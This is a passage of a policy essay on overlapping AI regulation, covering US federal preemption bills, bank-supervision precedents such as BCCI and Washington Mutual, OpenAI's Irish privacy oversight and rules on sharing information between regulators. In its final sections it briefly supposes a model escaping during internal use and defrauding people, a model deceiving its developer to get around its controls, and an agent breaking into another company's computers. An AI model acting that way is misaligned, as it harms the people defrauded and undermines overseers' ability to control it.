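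Neither Amodei's nor Hassabis's plan would put OpenAI under one regulator for everything. Both address severe risks, so privacy, consumer and competition authorities would keep their powers. Centralization has been similarly limited in the EU, where the AI Office has exclusive competence under the AI Act but several other European regulators still oversee ChatGPT.

### Should federal law override state law?

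Congress could reduce overlap within the United States through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Lawmakers proposed several versions in 2026.

In March, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws. House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act the same day to preserve them, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated the draft Great American AI Act, which proposes preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

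Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote their draft as the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covers, leaving states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum safety requirements and license independent organisations to assess the largest developers.

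Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill separately, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court.

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state AI laws | Status in December 2026 |
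|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft (March) | Overrides at least some | Not law |
| GUARDRAILS Act (March) | Preserves them | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Overrides some for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Overrides those on catastrophic risk, with no end date | Referred to two House committees; not law |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks (September) | Would override them | Not law; no text published by mid-September |

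LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates the referral to 23 July. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026). In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

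Much of the opposition to preemption comes from the states, and it is bipartisan. Axios reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress in June to remove preemption from the draft. They warned that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly.

Supporters of a single national law stress the cost of complying with many state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

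Groups concerned with AI safety are divided, mostly over the terms. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the FRONTIER Act's preemption never expires and that developers would first decide whether to release a risky model, although the government could halt it later. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of AI developers, was more positive about the narrower preemption and the auditing rules.

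The narrow version of preemption would probably save OpenAI less than the word "patchwork" suggests. It would presumably displace the main parts of California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but those laws mostly repeat each other, and repeated rules seem to cost less to follow than conflicting ones. The nine state lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users rest largely on consumer law, which the bill would leave alone, and Congress can't change EU rules. Preemption would save more if many states passed frontier laws that contradicted one another.

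States would also lose a chance to correct federal mistakes. Letting them exceed a federal minimum would preserve that chance, but it would allow inconsistent rules again. A compromise would let states help enforce the federal standard without writing their own, so developers would face only one set of rules.

### Britain's single financial regulator

Britain tried a much more ambitious merger in finance. In 1997 the government announced that it would combine nine regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which received its full powers in 2001. The FSA checked whether banks and insurers were financially sound and how they treated their customers. A group that sold mortgages, insurance and investments could deal with one authority and one rulebook.

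In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had relied too heavily on short-term borrowing. The FSA's own review found that it had assigned too few people to the bank, changed them too often and supervised their work poorly. Another large bank, RBS, needed a government rescue in 2008. In a 2011 report on RBS's failure, the FSA acknowledged that it had focused too much on how firms treated customers and too little on whether banks were sound.

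After the merger, the FSA still had to coordinate with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The FSA supervised individual banks, the Bank could lend to them in a crisis, and the Treasury controlled public money. A parliamentary committee criticised the three for lacking clear leadership during the run on Northern Rock.

In April 2013, Parliament replaced the Financial Services Authority with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which looks after the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which looks after customers and markets. The law requires them to coordinate. It also lets the Prudential Regulation Authority stop the Financial Conduct Authority from taking action that would threaten financial stability, so both know in advance that stability comes first if their aims conflict.

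This doesn't show that the merger caused the crisis, since the United States had several bank regulators and had bank failures too. But the FSA's admission about RBS points to a danger for an AI regulator with a very broad mandate. Such a regulator may receive thousands of complaints about a chatbot's prices or bad advice but none about a biological attack that hasn't happened, and its staff could easily come to focus on the complaints. A body limited to severe risks, as Amodei and Hassabis propose, would avoid this problem, but most of the overlap between regulators would remain.

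### Coordination instead of merger

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, argues that governments should usually coordinate agencies rather than merge them. Agencies with related tasks bring different expertise, and a merger is politically difficult and may only turn a dispute between agencies into one between departments of the merged agency. The paper examines coordination through duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint rulemaking and the White House.

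Car standards are a good example. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits cars' greenhouse gas emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets fuel economy standards. Both depend largely on how much fuel a car burns. In 2010 the two agencies issued a joint rule for model years 2012 to 2016 that let manufacturers meet both sets of standards with a single national fleet. California, which had its own emissions limits, agreed to accept compliance with the EPA's. Each authority kept its powers, but manufacturers no longer had to design for conflicting targets.

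Joint rule-writing of this kind seemed to reduce costs in the study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. An agreement like this is easier to make than a merger, but it is also easier to undo, and this one depended on authorities that wanted to agree. In 2019 and 2020, the Trump administration revoked California's permission to set its own limits and weakened the federal standards, which led to years of litigation.

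The FRONTIER Act would allow modest coordination alongside its preemption. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports that developers submit under the act. California's attorney general could then follow OpenAI's safety work without demanding a separate report. But state and federal officials would be reading the same documents, so the state would be much more likely to notice a problem that federal officials had ignored than one that OpenAI had left out.

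## Do companies choose or play off their regulators?

When several authorities could oversee a company, the company may be able to influence which of them does. Critics often conflate three claims: that some regulators are stricter than others, that companies move towards the lenient ones, and that regulators relax their standards to attract companies. Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, Ireland's privacy regulator could be more lenient than Germany's even if every American company in Dublin went there for the tax rate.

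The claims also need different evidence. To show that one regulator is stricter, researchers have to compare how two regulators treat the same company under the same rules, when the company chose neither regulator. To show that companies seek leniency, they have to show that companies switch regulators when strictness changes, and rule out other motives such as tax or a merger. To show that regulators compete by being lenient, they have to find a regulator that treats a company more leniently because the company might switch to it or leave it. Most of the evidence on all three claims comes from banking.

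### Are some regulators stricter than others?

American banks can choose between a national and a state charter, which is a licence to operate. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's supervisor and to a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many of these banks, normally every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year. The rotation also allows a fair comparison of the examiners because their turns depend on the calendar, so neither side should systematically find banks in worse shape than the other.

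Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often (*Inconsistent Regulators*, 2014). The figures below come from Agarwal and colleagues' 2013 working paper, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Rating changes at banks under rotation | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
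|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap in ratings was widest for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. Some began to adjust in the six months before a federal visit, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the gap in ratings.

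State leniency may have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. Banks with a gap one standard deviation larger were also 40% more likely to later become "problem banks" (those that examiners rate 4 or 5), perhaps because lenient examiners had delayed the necessary corrections. The economists acknowledged that they could not prove this. One weakness of the problem-bank finding is that trouble and strictness are both measured from the same ratings. The comparison of failure rates avoids that weakness, but the states' economies differ in many ways.

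State regulators were most lenient where unemployment was high, and those with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The economists found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope that banks would hire them. A regulator can therefore be lenient out of concern for the local economy, without wanting to attract companies.

The rotation itself seems to have softened supervision. Before it began, state and federal examiners both examined these banks in each cycle. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks that had only a federal supervisor. Alternating saved the banks some trouble but gave the stricter examiner less influence.

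### The state supervisors' reply

The association of state bank supervisors, CSBS (2012), objected to an early draft of the study in a letter to the economists. It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate closely, especially when they expect a downgrade, so a rating can't be attributed to one side alone. Regulators can also change a rating between examinations, as they often did during the financial crisis. CSBS also rejected the presumption that the harsher rating must be right, because examiners must use judgment and state officials know local conditions better.

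The association also objected to the economists' opening example, the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, because no state had regulated that bank. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison of ratings. The example remained in the 2013 version.

The point about coordination is less damaging than it first appears. If examiners privately agree on ratings, state and federal ratings should look more alike, yet a large difference remained. The letter also noted that in the draft, the FDIC was more likely both to downgrade and to upgrade the banks it shared with the states. In the 2013 version, however, it made 60% of those banks' downgrades and only 46% of their upgrades.

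The association's best argument is that harsher supervision isn't necessarily better. The link with bank failures suggests that state examiners were too lenient on average, but it can't show that the federal examiner was right about any particular bank. Similarly, if two authorities test an AI model and only one objects, the objection alone doesn't prove that the other was careless.

### Do companies move towards lenient regulators?

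A bank can keep the same supervisor and still escape strict supervision by moving risky business to another part of its group. Wagner (2023) explained how cooperation between supervisors can encourage this. If the supervisors of countries A and B start working together, a bank may find it harder to take risks in either country and may take them in country C instead.

In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) studied 268 supervisory cooperation agreements and found that when agreements covered only some of a banking group's operations, the group moved lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries outside those agreements. On average, this distorted a country's foreign lending by 21%, and the effect was stronger where supervision was weak.

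The strictest comparison was between banks from the same home country that operated in the same foreign country. Suppose two Spanish banks lend in Peru, but only one also has a subsidiary in Chile. Spain and Chile then agree to supervise banks together. If the bank with the Chilean subsidiary starts lending more in Peru than its rival, Peru's economy can't explain the difference, because both banks operate there. The subsidiaries that grew this way also borrowed more and became less profitable, so the extra lending probably made them riskier.

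The extra lending to countries outside the agreements is good evidence that companies respond to differences in supervision. It isn't evidence that regulators compete, since those countries did not have to relax anything to receive the lending and may not even have known why it came.

A frontier developer is less able to split its business this way, because it offers much the same models everywhere. But it could train or test a model in a country whose authorities take no part in joint oversight. If only a few authorities coordinate closely, they might therefore push the riskiest work to places where they can't observe it.

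### Do regulators relax their standards to attract companies?

Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, is the best-known case of a company that changed regulators. In 2007 it became a thrift, a savings bank that specialises in home loans. Its supervision moved from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the official inquiry into the financial crisis concluded that Countrywide wanted to escape its old regulators. The Comptroller's office had been looking harder at its property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticised a risky type of mortgage.

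The thrift office also had a reason to want Countrywide, because its funding came from fees paid by the companies it supervised. Countrywide executives told The Washington Post in 2008 that the office had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator. The switch didn't cause Countrywide's collapse. The company had made most of its bad loans under its previous regulators, and it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America within a year of switching. Congress decided in 2010 to abolish the office.

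Most banks that change charter have more ordinary reasons than forum shopping. State charters tend to suit small banks because the fees are lower and the application is simpler, while banks that want branches in many states often prefer a national charter. Mergers also lead to switches. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and later back again. Agarwal and colleagues found few switches in their sample, and banks were no more likely to switch when a federal examiner was in charge. This is weaker evidence against forum shopping than it seems, because a bank that left the state system for a national charter would still have had a federal supervisor.

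The economist Richard Rosen found in *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003) that banks that switched regulators tended to earn more afterward without becoming more likely to fail, which suggests that many were looking for a regulator that suited their business. However, Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve found in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014) that regulators gave incoming banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised. This is the most direct sign that regulators compete through leniency, although some banks may have been improving in ways the data didn't capture.

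### How OpenAI got a single privacy regulator

Until February 2024, every EU data protection authority could pursue OpenAI separately. Since then, Ireland's data protection authority has been OpenAI's lead authority under the one-stop-shop system. Because of this change, Italy later lost the €15 million fine it had imposed on OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
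| 20 March 2023 | A data leak exposes the titles of some users' conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms an Irish company |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT |
| 26 January 2024 | Italy opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the Irish company as OpenAI's establishment in the EU |
| 2 November 2024 | Italy imposes the fine and orders a six-month public information campaign |
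| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the decision |

Italy's authority had concluded, among other things, that OpenAI failed to report the leak to it, trained its models without identifying a legal basis and had no system for checking users' ages. It sent Ireland its files on the breaches it thought were still going on, but kept those on breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024, because OpenAI had no lead authority before then.

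The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this division and annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before another authority reaches a final decision. The judge reasoned that if an authority's power depended on whether a breach was finished, a court would have to examine the breach before knowing which authority could pursue it. She also noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

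It isn't clear that anyone can now punish OpenAI's conduct during the launch period. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argued that Italy had lost its power over that period and that Ireland had not gained any, because OpenAI had no Irish establishment at the time. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), instead expected the case to move to Ireland, which would take up the original allegations.

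The law firm's reading fits the Board's opinion better, because the opinion provides for cases to be transferred, not dropped. OpenAI argued in Rome that the case belonged with the Irish authority, so it would be awkward for it to claim the opposite in Dublin. But a company can't give an authority legal powers it lacks, and the Rome court never examined whether Ireland could act on the earlier conduct. Ireland is not known to have decided the matter. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted in June 2026 that Italy's authority could still appeal to the country's highest court, but no appeal is publicly known.

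The ruling could matter more for other companies in the future. Christakis and Monga gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no EU establishment and faces separate investigations by about a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek opened a genuine European headquarters shortly before the first fine, then under the Rome court's reasoning all of those authorities would have to stop their investigations.

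American banking law is more cautious about letting companies switch regulators. Since 2010, a bank under a formal order to fix a serious problem generally can't switch by changing its charter unless its current regulator accepts the plan for fixing the problem. A similar rule in the EU could let the original authority finish a case that had reached an advanced stage.

### Was OpenAI forum shopping?

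The dates don't support the accusation that OpenAI went to Ireland to escape Italy's fine. OpenAI formed its Irish company six days before Italy blocked ChatGPT. In December 2023, before Italy opened formal proceedings, it told European users that this company would take over responsibility for their data on 15 February 2024. But Italy had been investigating since spring 2023, so OpenAI knew a penalty was possible when it set that date.

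OpenAI very likely wanted one lead authority instead of many, as almost any company would. But it could have had that with a headquarters in France or Germany, so this doesn't explain why it chose Ireland. Low corporate tax, the English language and the many technology workers in Dublin are plausible reasons. So is the reputation of Ireland's privacy regulator, which its European peers had repeatedly overruled by then. Without OpenAI's internal documents, or at least a list of the other countries it considered, outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

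EU law partly limits a company's choice of regulator. According to the National Law Review, the European Data Protection Board has reiterated that the GDPR does not permit forum shopping and that objective criteria determine a company's main establishment. Two days before Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment, the Board issued an opinion confirming that an EU headquarters counts only if it makes the decisions about personal data, as Digital Policy Alert recorded. This should prevent a developer from choosing its regulator by setting up a headquarters in name only, but the developer can still move the real decisions, and the people who make them, to the country whose regulator it prefers.

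### Leaving a market or moving headquarters

A developer can also avoid a regulator by keeping a product out of that regulator's jurisdiction. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information. Google launched Bard there a month later, with clearer privacy notices and more controls for users. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold a new group of models from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

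Bard's delay shows the system working, since the regulator got changes before the product launched in the EU. Meta's announcement also put pressure on European politicians, who don't want their voters and businesses to miss out. But a company may be unsure what the law requires, and it will rarely admit that it is bargaining. A threat to stay out of the EU market is most believable when it concerns a single feature or model. OpenAI would lose a great deal by withdrawing altogether, because ChatGPT has so many users there.

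Moving headquarters achieves less, because most of the laws that apply to OpenAI depend on its users or its products rather than on where it is based. If it moved to Texas, it would still have to obey California's consumer law when it served Californians. Location matters more for California's power over OpenAI's charitable foundation. In September 2025, while California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The following month the attorney general announced that he would not oppose the restructuring, and listed a commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

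That commitment suggests that he cared whether OpenAI stayed, but it doesn't show that he accepted weaker safeguards in return. Delaware's attorney general, who had less to lose from a move, also let the plan go ahead.

### Letting developers choose a private regulator

Some reformers want developers to choose their regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the scheme. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball expects competition to keep costs down and encourage better methods, such as using AI to monitor AI.

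He anticipated that developers might flock to the most lenient body, and included several safeguards:

- The commission would audit the private bodies and could revoke the licence of one that ignored its clients' failures. All of that body's clients would then lose their protection.
- A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose its protection in any case.
- The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during internal use and defrauded people. Consumer and civil rights law would also still apply.
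- The law could limit how many of a private body's staff came from the AI industry, or require them to sell their shares in developers.

The threat of losing protection gives each developer a reason to avoid a body with careless clients, but the savings from choosing a lenient body may outweigh that risk. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $30 million a year but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that the commission revokes the body's licence. The developer would be better off with a stricter body only if losing its protection would cost more than $3 billion ($30 million ÷ 0.01). A company facing possible liability for a catastrophe might well expect a loss that large, but one worried only about ordinary lawsuits might not.

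The commission might also hesitate to revoke a private body's licence, which is its main sanction. There are only a few frontier developers, so a single private body could oversee several of the most important ones, and revoking its licence would punish all of them for one client's failure. Developers could come to expect the commission never to do it, much as large banks may expect a government rescue.

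A government could keep several private bodies but assign developers to them on a fixed rotation, like the one for bank examiners. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient body with their business, but the scheme would lose some of the price competition that Ball wants. In banking, state examiners upgraded banks more often than federal examiners did, which suggests that a lenient body might undo a strict one's work when its turn came.

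## Why do gaps remain when many regulators are watching?

Even a company that has no say in who regulates it can escape scrutiny. Several authorities may watch it for years and all miss the same danger, usually for one or more of these reasons:

- no law covers the risk, as when Ofcom could examine X over Grok's images but not xAI;
- each authority relies on another to deal with it;
- an authority that knows about the risk may not legally tell the others;
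- a lead authority keeps the others out.

Two failed banks make good test cases, because official investigators later read the supervisors' files.

### BCCI, a bank without a home

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company and one main subsidiary in Luxembourg, another in the Cayman Islands, and its real headquarters in London. US Senate investigators concluded in *The Regulators*, a chapter of their 1992 report on the bank, that BCCI chose this structure to avoid regulation.

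Luxembourg's supervisor was formally in charge of BCCI, but 98% of the group's business lay outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman Islands barely supervised banks. The Bank of England, which supervised banks in Britain, regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and so as somebody else's responsibility. Until 1987 the group had two auditors, so neither saw all the books.

In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead regulator. The Bank discouraged the idea. One of its directors later told Members of Parliament, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December, Bank of England examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One official reported that BCCI's true head office was there and that the Bank was in effect its main supervisor. The official recommended that the Bank offer BCCI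 a better legal status in Britain if BCCI moved its head-office staff elsewhere.

Luxembourg then pressed for a supervisory college. Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland were the first members, and they met in spring 1988. A British minister told Parliament that having a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, had made the college easier to set up (Hansard, 1991). At the first meeting the supervisors heard about enormous loans to a few borrowers, but they didn't ask when BCCI would reduce them. They considered inviting more countries, perhaps including the United States. A BCCI executive objected that such a large college would be unmanageable. He had another reason to object, since BCCI secretly controlled an American bank, First American, and the loans would have revealed this.

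In 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of BCCI's largest borrowers weren't paying interest, and the supervisors still demanded nothing specific. In April 1990 the firm reported "false and deceitful" transactions to the Bank of England. The Bank feared a run by depositors, so it kept the report secret while Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family, the main shareholders, put in more capital. That spring the Federal Reserve asked about BCCI's loans against First American shares, but the Bank withheld what it knew. Senate investigators estimated that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

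A Manhattan district attorney eventually alerted the Federal Reserve about BCCI. In June 1991 Price Waterhouse reported fraud on a significant scale at the bank, and on 5 July the Bank of England led an international closure of it.

Two official inquiries blamed the Bank to different degrees. Lord Justice Bingham, investigating for the British government, concluded that it had relied on Luxembourg for too long and should have pursued its leads more vigorously, but that there had been no cover-up (Hansard (1992)). The Senate investigators thought the Bank had inadvertently become a partner in a cover-up. They were somewhat gentler on the Federal Reserve, which had given them documents and witnesses. But both inquiries described the Bank as having plenty of warnings and hoping another authority would take charge.

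Reliance on others therefore explains most of the BCCI failure. Secrecy law played a smaller part than it might seem, because the Bank of England was arranging a rescue and so also had its own reason to stay silent. The law also left a gap, since the Federal Reserve had little power over BCCI's state-licensed American branches. No lead authority shut the others out. The college's members knew that nobody was in charge, and forming the college did not put anyone in charge.

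Supervisors responded with the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), under which every international bank should have a home supervisor that can oversee the whole group and collect information from its foreign offices. If a bank has no such supervisor, a host country should keep it out or properly supervise the local business itself. But the Committee could not agree on a minimum standard for sharing information and left that to be settled case by case.

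OpenAI has no such home authority, so if the rule applied to AI, a host country would have to either keep the company out or supervise it without a home regulator's help. The EU has in effect chosen supervision, since it gave the AI Office powers over foreign developers.

### Washington Mutual and the excluded insurer

Washington Mutual, a savings bank that had lent heavily to risky home buyers, failed on 25 September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history. The bank's main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had begun supervising Countrywide the year before. The FDIC insured Washington Mutual's deposits and would have had to pay if the bank's assets fell short.

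The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had one examiner assigned full-time to Washington Mutual, but it needed permission from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to send more. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank was in trouble or heading for it, such as by citing a poor official rating, which the OTS itself assigned. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, called this logic "circular" because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

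| Year | How the OTS answered the FDIC's request for access |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Agreed, but kept the FDIC away from a subprime lender that belonged to the bank's parent company |
| 2006 | Refused; two months later, let the FDIC's assigned examiner work at the bank while OTS staff were there |
| 2007 | Agreed, but barred the FDIC from reading home-loan files |
| 2008 | Agreed, but complained that nine examiners were too many and told them not to take part in its examination |

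The loan files mattered because careless lending was a major cause of the failure, and the FDIC already suspected that OTS examiners had not read the files closely enough.

The agencies also disagreed about the bank's rating, on a scale where 5 is the worst. The OTS rated it 2 until February 2008 and then 3. By the summer the FDIC wanted a 4, because it thought the bank needed $5 billion more capital. A senior OTS official replied that regional staff should finish discussing the matter first. The OTS changed its rating to 4 on 18 September, a week before the bank failed. The FDIC could have acted alone, but normally only after giving the OTS 60 days to act and then winning a vote of its own board, on which the OTS's director sat.

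The FDIC had been noting rising risk in its internal reports since 2004, but it agreed with the OTS's official ratings until 2008 because borrowers were still repaying their loans. The visits it made before then didn't change its mind. Seeing the loan files might have, but nobody can know, so we can't conclude that the OTS caused the failure by keeping the FDIC out.

The rules even required one regulator to rely on another. The FDIC had to base the bank's insurance premium largely on the OTS's rating. In June 2008 the FDIC's own analysts gave the bank their worst grade, but it was still in the second-best of four categories for insurance purposes.

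The two agencies had made their agreement partly to spare banks duplicate examinations. Under the agreement, the FDIC was to rely on the OTS's work wherever possible, which reduced duplication and also helped create the gap.

### What the law lets authorities tell one another

Most regulators owe a duty of secrecy to the companies they oversee. A British official can commit a crime by revealing what Ofcom has learned about a business, unless a legal exception, which lawyers call a "gateway", applies. A gateway usually specifies who may receive the information and for what purpose, and normally permits sharing without requiring it. An authority that prefers to keep quiet, as the Bank of England did, can often do so lawfully.

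Purpose limits restrict what an authority can do with information it has obtained. Because of these limits, Commission officials need OpenAI's consent to transfer evidence between an AI Act case and a Digital Services Act case.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one outsider generally loses the right to withhold it from others, and most federal appeals courts make no exception for regulators. If OpenAI's lawyers investigate why a model escaped from a test and the company voluntarily gives their report to a regulator, people suing OpenAI may be able to obtain it too. The rules also differ between jurisdictions. In EU competition cases, for example, the European Commission can read advice from a company's in-house lawyers, which American law would usually protect.

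Trade secrets are commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential, such as how it trains a model. Regulators can usually obtain trade secrets, but US federal officials commit a crime if they disclose them without legal authority. A company may also worry that a second regulator will have to release them under a freedom-of-information law.

Classified material is the hardest to share. The recipient needs a security clearance and a need to know, and the agency that produced the material often decides who else may see it. Most privacy and consumer regulators have few staff with clearances.

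### Agreements that make sharing easier

A memorandum of understanding can set out whom to call and how to word a request, but it can't give regulators the legal authority to share information, as some members of bank supervisory colleges found.

Securities regulators found a way round this in 2002, when their international organisation, IOSCO, drew up one multilateral memorandum to supplement the many agreements between pairs of countries. The memorandum isn't legally binding and doesn't override national law (IOSCO, 2012). But a regulator can sign only after a group of its peers has checked that its national law lets it obtain and share the evidence the memorandum lists, including bank and brokerage records. If the law doesn't, the country has to change it first. Countries have a good reason to do so, because securities regulators must sign to become full members of IOSCO.

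By the end of 2024, 130 of 157 eligible authorities had signed IOSCO's information-sharing agreement, and they exchanged information 6,359 times that year, up from 526 in 2006 (IOSCO). IOSCO's 2026 work programme lists 131 signatories. A stricter 2017 version also covers audit papers, telephone and internet records, and compelled interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU* by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. Only 32 jurisdictions had applied to join it by the end of 2024, so countries seem less willing to change their laws when the requirements are stricter.

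The rise in exchanges is good evidence that regulators find the agreement useful, though it doesn't show how many cases they won as a result. The agreement also serves enforcement, where a regulator investigating insider dealing can name the account it wants to see, but an AI regulator that wants early warning of a dangerous ability may not know what to ask for.

Since 2006, American banking law has let a bank give privileged documents to federal, state or foreign bank supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. Federal agencies can also pass such documents to one another on the same terms. These rules remove a strong reason for a bank's lawyers to hold back an honest account of what went wrong. AI developers have no equivalent protection under that law.

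### What Brussels and California may pass on

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore send a worrying finding about an OpenAI model to Britain or Canada if such an agreement were in place and no other rule, such as a limit on how the information may be used, prevented it.

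California's frontier AI act lets the state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general share reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from developers' employees, with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sharing a report, officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The act exempts these reports from the state's public records law. It doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients, so the EU's AI Office can't count on hearing from California about an incident at OpenAI.

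### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a new model internally long before releasing it, for example to write software or to help build the next model. The public can't misuse an unreleased model, but the model may have weaker safeguards than a released one and access to the company's most sensitive systems. The table shows who must be told about internal use.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's act |
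|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meant for the EU market will pass a computing threshold | No report to the state |
| Internal use | Unclear whether the duties apply | Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Serious incident | The developer tells the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, if the Act applies | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |

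In the EU, an exemption for internal use adds to the uncertainty created by the wording about placing a model on the market. A recital of the AI Act exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. If OpenAI used an unreleased model to write much of ChatGPT's code, the AI Office could argue that the model was essential to a product, and OpenAI could answer that customers never use it directly. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before release, which supports OpenAI's position.

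California's law is clearer about internal use, but the state learns only what the developer has chosen to assess. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, that counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer.

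The summaries on internal use are also the hardest documents for other authorities to obtain. The Californian office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision on passing reports to other bodies doesn't mention them, so a state privacy or consumer official may never learn what they contain.

### Who is relying on whom?

Many businesses build products on a frontier developer's model, and their regulators may assume that somebody else has checked it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, described how information fails to pass along this supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers may not hear about those weaknesses, probably because the developer treats them as confidential. A financial regulator can therefore get honest answers from a bank about its AI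 adviser and still miss a flaw that OpenAI knows about.

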